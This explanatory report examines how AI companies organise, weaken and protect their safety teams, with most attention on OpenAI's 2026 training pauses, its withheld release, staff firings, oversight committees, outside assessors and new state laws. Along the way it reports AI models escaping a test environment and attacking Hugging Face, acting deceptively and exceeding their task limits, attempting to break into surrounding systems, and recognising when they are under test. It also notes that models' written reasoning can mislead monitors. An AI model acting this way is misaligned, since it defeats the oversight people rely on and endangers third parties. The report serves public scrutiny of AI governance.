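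The experiments also provide little evidence about whether independent checkers survive. Researchers raised the money for Gujarat's central pool and ran the system for two years, so no factory manager or hostile minister could cut its budget during the trial. Neither the audit trial nor the inspection lottery varied the pace of work, so they can't establish whether independent checkers cope better when that pace doubles.

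An organisation that makes many similar decisions could test some of this itself. A platform could randomly assign product changes to reviewers whom the product team pays and evaluates or to reviewers from a central office. A separate team could then recheck a fifth of the decisions in each group. Comparing the two groups' errors and the harm reported after launch would provide direct evidence about internal reporting lines. The main difficulty is that even thousands of product changes might include too few serious harms to reveal a difference, because such harms are rare.

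## Safety teams at AI companies: reorganisations, pauses and withheld releases

The evidence about AI companies' safety teams comes from company statements, leaks and former employees rather than randomised studies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has the fullest public record. Between 2024 and early 2026 it broke up three teams concerned with the dangers or purpose of advanced AI, and it disputes a report that it has since broken up a fourth. But in the second half of 2026 it paused some of its most important training twice and held back a new model shortly before its planned launch.

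### OpenAI's teams since 2023

| Team | Work | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved it as both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Until October 2024 | OpenAI absorbed it into other departments |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission of benefiting humanity | September 2024 to early 2026 | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other teams |
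| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks | From late 2023 | Disputed |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Only Preparedness was clearly a harm-review unit, because its main job was to assess the company's own models. The other three did research, gave advice or promoted the mission, but they too relied on OpenAI's leaders for staff and money.

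When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, it made an unusually specific promise to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the team's problem over four years. That could mean a fifth of its existing machines for all four years, or a fixed total worth about 5 percent a year. Either way, the allocation would not grow when OpenAI bought more chips. If its computing power quadrupled, a fifth of the original amount would be only 5 percent of the new total.

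OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power it was promised, according to a Fortune report cited by the newsletter Obsolete. Jan Leike, who led the team with cofounder Ilya Sutskever, said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The promise had little force because the leaders who made it also decided each week how to divide the computing power.

Many of the researchers left too. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), the former governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. He thought they were "individually giving up" as the company focused on products. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety. The estimate comes from a critic who had already resigned. Still, the departures are consistent with the credibility loop in the MIT model of NASA,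 in which a safety group that loses standing also loses its best people.

The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years. Brundage said that no leading AI company was ready for AGI and gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the third team's leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed on as the company's "chief futurist". A spokesperson called the team's closure a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Achiam had left OpenAI by August 2026.

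All three teams ended when their leaders left or changed jobs. A leader's departure may have given OpenAI a convenient moment to close a team, or the leader may have left because the team had already lost influence. Either way, none of the three was secure enough to continue without its leader.

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's original rules for its Preparedness team, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, made the team responsible for testing the limits of models' abilities and writing reports. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed the reports and advised the company's leaders, who made the decisions. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lets leaders approve or reject the group's recommendations. Under these rules, Preparedness therefore supplied evidence for release decisions but had no authority to stop a release.

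OpenAI's preparedness team changed leaders often. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. The next, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 to work on healthcare. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired a new head from Anthropic, Dylan Scandinaro, who moved to another job after about five months.

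In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The timing drew attention because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI companies reported several such incidents that summer. OpenAI, which was preparing to go public, described the changes as streamlining.

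The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the Financial Times report and added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

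Both accounts describe senior people who each handle one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. If they do, as OpenAI says, a shared safety manager could compare the risks and defend an unwelcome finding. If each specialist answered only to the head of a product or research group, the team would have been fully absorbed. However, The Next Web also reports that OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation in July, so Jain might answer to someone who is also responsible for producing better models. Safety managers at NASA's Marshall centre were in a similar position before the Challenger accident.

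The reorganisation looks more like a decision about priorities than the slow effect of operational tempo and an excessive caseload. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the core business, and the company had reshuffled many other departments.

### Closeness to the work or a separate voice

The best argument for spreading safety work across teams is that a central office can end up recording warnings that nobody acts on. Its staff may also assess models they hardly know, whereas a biologist or security specialist who works with the engineers can notice a problem during training, when it is easier to fix. The Next Web points out that many security departments have moved in this direction and considered it an improvement.

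The advantage of a separate team is that it is clear whose job it was to object. That makes it harder for managers to lose a warning between departments. A separate team also gives reviewers colleagues whose careers don't depend on the next release, and it can see risks that arise from a combination of traits. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds a model's hacking skills acceptable if the model obeys instructions, while another group finds its occasional disobedience acceptable if it can do little damage. Both judgements could be reasonable, but the model could still be dangerous because it can hack and sometimes disobeys.

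OpenAI's arrangement can keep both advantages if Jain has the time and standing to combine the findings. Outsiders would learn most about the arrangement from a case in which the specialists objected to a launch that OpenAI's leaders badly wanted. They would learn less from a delay when everyone was already worried.

### Shorter tests before release

The clearest sign of operational tempo at OpenAI is the time given to safety testing. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing had shrunk from months to days. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson said OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and disputed that the description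 was fair.

A shorter testing period does not necessarily mean weaker tests. According to AI News, OpenAI expanded its automated evaluations in 2025 because updates were becoming more frequent and relied less on large new training runs. Software can rerun thousands of standard questions overnight, and experts still carry out some deeper studies. But automated tests check only for dangers that someone has already thought of, and people need time to discover others. One tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

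OpenAI also published some safety reports late and omitted others. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a report, saying none was needed because the model was not at the frontier. It had released its research tool Deep Research weeks before publishing the report on it, which described the tool as a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed OpenAI's new safety framework in April 2025 but criticised the company for quietly dropping a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

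The same framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed. The clause is partly reasonable, because one company's restraint does less good if the public can get the same capability elsewhere. But it also means OpenAI could loosen the standard its own reviewers apply because a competitor was less careful.

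By September 2026, releases were coming even faster. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes releases at "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra early that month, two more models about three weeks later and another planned for October.

### The decisions that slowed OpenAI in 2026

Four decisions in under two months went against that pace.

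| Decision | What raised the alarm | Known cost | Did an incident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in some training, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and tests of Astra | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Yes |
| Delay to GPT-6 Astra, August | OpenAI's tests and expert assessments | Less than four weeks from warning to release | Yes, with a different model |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | An incident during training | 11 days | Yes |
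| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 28 September | Researchers' concerns and poor test results | The planned October launch | Yes, but not one publicly linked to this version |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, and evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework.

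The second warning came from the kind of work Preparedness was founded to do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 6 August the company concluded from tests and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Nobody outside the company had to find the problem first, although the earlier incident had probably made everyone readier to act on the result.

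OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating but judged its new safeguards sufficient. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that Astra might be critical. Engineers may have done the necessary work in that time, since much of it was already under way, but the short delay gives some support to people who doubt how much the warning constrained the launch.

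The September pause began with another incident, on the 20th, which showed that part of OpenAI's argument for the safety of a training run was wrong. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the halt to all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

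OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed the limits of its task. Press accounts disagree on whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled the model. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI gave up the October release but planned to use the same underlying model for later versions.

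#### Who decided

OpenAI has mostly described these decisions as the company's, without naming the person who made them or anyone who disagreed. Altman, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the research vice-president Amelia Glaese all spoke about the August measures. Jain, the head of safety, announced the decision on GPT-6.1, which is some evidence that she had standing in the new structure. It does not show whether she could have stopped the launch if Altman had wanted to proceed.

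No regulator is known to have ordered any of the four decisions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Lawmakers and technical experts, however, were pressing for more caution, so the decisions were voluntary but made under some outside pressure.

OpenAI did create something close to stop authority for individual training runs. Under the August rules, the most serious monitoring alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers faced. However, the rule covers only training and testing, and the leadership still decides on releases.

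It also depends on the monitors detecting a problem. They rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research has found this reasoning is not always an accurate guide to the model's aims. Pachocki said OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

Ending a pause takes judgement too. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the company never published its standard for deciding that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out initial guidelines for the safety documents the company thinks developers should have to produce before continuing such training. It describes full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, as an aspiration. Without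 a fixed standard, outsiders can't tell whether a company ended a pause because the danger had fallen or because the company had lost patience.

#### What it cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no sum. The most concrete figure is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not pay for it.

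That figure isn't comparable with the 20 percent promised to Superalignment, but the ways the two were resourced can be compared. Superalignment had to ask for a share of a limited supply. Monitoring is now a condition of running the models, so its resources should grow automatically as OpenAI runs them more. A review unit resourced this way would be less likely to fall behind when tempo rises, at least in the work that machines can do.

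Withholding GPT-6.1 also had a commercial cost. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson considers the suspicion that the company was merely advertising its model's power, and replies that many of the people involved sincerely fear the technology and that investors were reacting badly to talk of danger. Both motives could have been present, but giving up a planned launch is an expensive way to get publicity.

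A pause can also benefit the company. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom says in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription to preserve capacity for existing customers. Machines that are not training a model might serve those customers, so a pause would cost the company less than it appears to.

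#### Whether staff can still object

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni says they lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said an investigation had found the three broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

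The public facts can't settle this. A company whose models can find dangerous software flaws has good reason to control information, and a real breach could justify dismissal even if the person meant well. But the three warned that the firings had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, which could be true whichever account is correct. The GPT-6.1 decision started when researchers voiced concerns, so a loss of candour would weaken a safeguard that had just worked.

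Several leaders with safety or ethics roles had already left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Achiam; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group. Commercial executives left in the same weeks, and a source told Axios that the changes removed underperforming leaders. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was targeting safety staff, but the reviewers still lost experienced allies just before the busiest releases of the year.

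### Other companies

Microsoft offers the most direct evidence of tempo outside OpenAI. Its ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to seven, and Microsoft dismissed those seven in March 2023. In a recording that journalists obtained, a vice-president told the team that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft said it remained committed to responsible AI and had expanded both its central Office of Responsible AI and the number of people doing this work in product teams. If so, its overall capacity for responsible AI work may not have fallen.

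Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to the group building generative AI. It said they would continue to support responsible development across the company, a similar assurance to the one it gave when it dissolved Facebook's civic integrity team. Meta also postponed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025, but press reports attributed the delay to disappointing performance. A delayed release therefore can't be counted as a success for safety reviewers unless the reason for it is known.

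At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was a "dead org". Musk answered that safety was everyone's job and dismissed the idea of a powerless department that exists to reassure outsiders. This is the argument for absorbing safety work into other teams. Musk is right that a symbolic unit is weak, but a company can also fix that by giving the unit power. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies objected. xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a report in August.

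Google had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune found, according to Obsolete, that this broke Google's commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model, and it published a short report in April. The complaint is about documentation and doesn't establish that safety staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had too little time or that managers overruled them.

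Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded partly over safety concerns, has changed its commitments too. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, but TIME reported in February 2026 that it had dropped the promise. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that pausing unilaterally would not help if competitors were racing ahead. As with OpenAI's clause about rivals, competition led the company to change the rule itself before any reviewer had to apply it to a particular model.

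OpenAI and Anthropic partly reversed roles in August 2026. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that no pause on its most capable models was necessary if the safeguards in the report were followed. The choice to pause does not by itself show which company was safer, because a company with reliable controls has less need to stop. Anthropic's position could reflect better safeguards or a stronger wish to keep going.

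In April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find software flaws, only to selected organisations. A company can therefore restrict a release without a public scandal forcing it to. Limited access also let Anthropic work with valuable partners, so it gave up less than it would have by withholding the model from everyone.

Reports of shortened testing are about OpenAI far more often than the other five companies. That may reflect a real difference, or OpenAI's staff and outside testers may talk to journalists more. None of the six consistently publishes how many days it spent testing each release, so a fair ranking isn't possible.

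### What the public record leaves out

Safety reviewers' quiet successes leave as little trace at AI companies as they did at NASA. If a reviewer persuades engineers to change a model early in training, the release goes ahead on time with no pause to announce. Leaders can also overrule a reviewer without the public knowing, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its leaders have rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

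The public cases are unrepresentative because they come from companies announcing decisions that make them look careful and from former employees describing decisions that made them leave. Even personnel changes can go unannounced at first. The public learned weeks late, from a LinkedIn post, that Candela had left Preparedness. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that even people inside could hardly tell what the company had promised and whether anyone was keeping those promises. Interviews with staff would therefore fill only some of the gaps.

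Fazl Barez of Oxford, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed the decision to halt the roll-out of GPT-6.1 but wanted a way to determine how the company had reached it. It would help to know, for each release, how many days reviewers had with the final version, how many objections they raised, and how many of those the leadership rejected. These numbers would not capture informal influence, and managers could discourage staff from recording objections. But a sharp fall in testing days as releases multiplied would be direct evidence of tempo putting pressure on review.

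Outside tests already provide a partial check on the quality of internal reviews. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described it as the company's most aligned model so far, meaning the one most likely to act as intended. In one of OpenAI's tests, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. According to Jackson, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September, less than four weeks after the launch, that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Astra often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, and the scenarios differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that OpenAI's reviewers cleared the model without finding a weakness that outsiders later reported.

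## Rules and structures meant to protect AI safety teams

Most safety staff at AI companies can only advise against a release. The power to stop one belongs to senior executives and, at OpenAI, also to a committee of its nonprofit parent. Companies have recently let in outside assessors, and several governments now require published safety plans. Few of these arrangements would prevent a company from dissolving its safety team.

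### OpenAI's advisory group and safety committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company makes recommendations to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, for a final decision. Top leaders can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

The same leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, so they could drop a persistent critic after a year without breaking any rule. OpenAI wants regular turnover to bring in fresh perspectives, but one-year terms leave members far less secure than the director of Naval Reactors, who serves for eight years. The group has the final say on some smaller matters, such as whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework.

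OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (Fortune, 2024), so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent of management, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee, along with the full board, has the authority to delay a release.

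The committee gained firmer protection in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments in return for not objecting. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. On safety matters, the company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

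The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. This is weaker than a right to refuse the change, but neither party can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI's leaders would therefore find it much harder to abolish this committee than the Safety Advisory Group.

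Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, read the deal as giving the committee a "pretty active role", according to KPBS (2025).

Later testimony supports Bartlett's reading. In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, welcomed this but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The two delays are better evidence of the committee's effect than its formal powers, but how much they show depends on how long they lasted and what changed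 in the meantime.

The committee's weakness is its limited capacity. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. But in September 2026 every member of that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of the directors who would ask for more oversight would be subject to it themselves.

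That month the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had led similar work at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and the committee. He will observe the company's board without a vote, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment appears to meet Delaware's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. It also gives the committee a member who can question technical claims directly, but it does not provide any staff. The statute behind the Pentagon's Center of Excellence had a similar gap, since it preserved the office but not the staff needed to run it.

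### Reviews at each stage

In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages for a model: research, use by its own staff and release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets separate safeguards for each stage. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

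The review before staff use is valuable because it comes before OpenAI has announced a launch date. A model in staff use has access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so it could already do damage. But the advisory group "may" check a decision and does not have to, and the Preparedness Framework leaves final decisions to the leadership. OpenAI created these reviews and could presumably remove them.

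OpenAI can also now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The incident of 20 September shows why someone must be ready to give that order. Monitoring software detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. A faster shutdown would have saved little of that time if most of it was spent deciding what to do.

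### Anthropic's officer and trust

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide together whether the safeguards on a dangerous model are good enough to proceed. Before acting on a decision to proceed, they must share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the officer and the chief executive must both agree, the officer has a veto, which is more power than OpenAI's advisory group has. But the policy gives the officer no fixed term, and a chief executive or board that disliked a veto could replace the officer.

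In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the company's chief science officer. Kaplan had enough standing to refuse the chief executive, but he also helped lead the research that produces the models.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust works more indirectly. Anthropic's 2023 description, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, says the trustees have no financial stake in the company and gain the power to elect a majority of its board. They cannot stop a release themselves, but they could elect directors who care about safety and replace those who ignore it. That would take far longer than a typical launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

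| Body or process | Who could remove or weaken it | Authority over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Advice |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | OpenAI's leadership | Required step, but leaders decide |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board, within its agreements with two states | Can stop a release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or board | Shared decision under the 2024 policy |
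| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A large majority of shareholders | None directly; elects directors |

### Outside assessors

An outside assessor doesn't depend on the company for promotion, but it needs the company's permission to see unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI both made new agreements about this access in late 2026.

Anthropic's arrangement is the more generous, judging by the terms the companies have published. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

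OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception, while Transluce and Goodfire develop tools for examining how models work and behave. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each of the four groups works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

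| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow | Confidential information |
| Stop authority | None | None |

A narrow scope can keep assessors from examining the model or decision that most needs attention, but four organisations with different methods may notice problems that one alone would miss. Delays matter more as releases speed up. If a company launches a new model every month, a report held back for six weeks may describe a model that customers have already stopped using.

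Redactions are hard for readers to judge because they cannot see what the company removed. But companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that attackers could exploit. A fair compromise would be to let the assessor state publicly whether the redactions changed the report's overall conclusions.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less power, because a bank examiner's agency can order the bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish. Nothing in the announced terms prevents either company from ending its arrangement if it becomes inconvenient.

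Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. This became a current concern when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations. They wrote that internal policies were "being developed in real time" during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

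The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. The November agreements show that OpenAI did not end that work. But if employees don't know what they may tell an assessor, they will probably say as little as possible, whoever was right about the firings.

### What the laws require

The new laws mostly require AI developers to write plans and report incidents.

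| Rule | Main duties | Protection for a safety team |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | For individual whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Mainly indirect |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Indirect, through the audits |
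| EU code of practice | Assign responsibility and resources for serious risks | Partial, but the company chooses the structure |

California's SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own safety framework. The developer must explain how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks and what internal governance it uses, and must not make misleading claims about following the framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully dissolve its safety team by rewriting the relevant passage. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

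Johnston's group has nevertheless tried to use the law, alleging that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. The group argued that if OpenAI's safety rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. A vague plan is harder to enforce, so the law gives companies some reason to avoid precise promises.

OpenAI now has two safety plans. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code, while the Preparedness Framework covers the company's own, partly voluntary rules. Not For Private Gain calls the first a watered-down version of the second. For example, under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the Frontier Governance Framework contains no such rule. OpenAI says the Preparedness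 Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

The newer plan is stricter in one respect, because it covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But if only the newer plan is enforceable under SB 53, OpenAI could not be fined for breaking the rule most likely to halt a dangerous project.

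SB 53 helps reviewers most directly by protecting whistleblowers. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most of a model-testing team. A company may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

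This protects individuals, but not their team's budget or access to models. The law's list of recipients also leaves out private assessors such as METR, so a tester who takes a concern to METR without permission has less protection than one who writes to the attorney general, even though METR may understand the problem sooner.

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) by The Paypers. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, which could easily be less than the cost of delaying a popular model. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of annual revenue.

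*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. An auditor who compared a developer's promises with its records could discover that a safety team had lost its staff or had too little time for its tests. Whether auditors look for this depends on how the state defines their task, and checking only that the required documents exist would reveal very little.

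The EU code of practice comes closest to protecting a review unit. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must say who oversees serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors the work, and who gives independent assurance. They must also provide the people, money, information and computing power this work needs, and promote a culture in which staff can raise concerns.

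These are the right subjects, but the code doesn't require a particular team or reporting line. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act is more specific, requiring large platforms to have an independent compliance head who reports to the management body. OpenAI's legal plan assigns responsibility mainly to two of its companies, OpenAI OpCo for California and OpenAI Ireland for the EU. The Irish company's board exercises oversight "for EU purposes". For details of who decides on releases, OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive makes the final decision.

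### Following an objection through OpenAI

Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds that a new model sometimes breaks out of its test environment to finish a task. The tester thinks the company shouldn't release it. Under OpenAI's published rules, the objection would have to get through the following stages:

1. The safety team's managers decide how seriously to take it. They may consider the evidence too thin, or a frightened tester may never raise the matter. The reporting line offers limited protection. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, describes a plan to put one executive in charge of both research and safety.

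2. The team writes up its results for the Safety Advisory Group. The objection can get lost here if it doesn't fit the framework, which sets thresholds only for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Undermining safeguards is in a separate category for further research. OpenAI may also treat the model as a minor update that existing reports already cover, which would bypass a full review.

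3. The Safety Advisory Group considers the evidence. It can ask for deeper tests, call for stronger safeguards or recommend release. The framework tells it to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If the members disagree, the chair decides.

4. The chief executive or a designated deputy can reject the group's recommendation and accept the remaining risk. They can also decide before the group has finished.

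5. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule them and halt the release. It first has to learn of the objection, and company leaders brief it on major releases. A short briefing may leave the objection out or make it sound resolved. The committee may also hear the whole case and side with management.

6. If the committee allows the release, only outside routes remain. An assessor may publish the finding, possibly after a delay, and the tester may contact the California attorney general. Either could lead to public pressure or legal action, but neither has a direct way to stop the launch.

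Somebody openly overrules the objection only at the third, fourth and fifth stages. At the other stages, it can disappear without anyone deciding against it. If each of the first four stages passed a serious objection along nine times out of ten (a rate invented for illustration), about a third of serious objections would never reach the committee, the only body that can overrule the chief executive.

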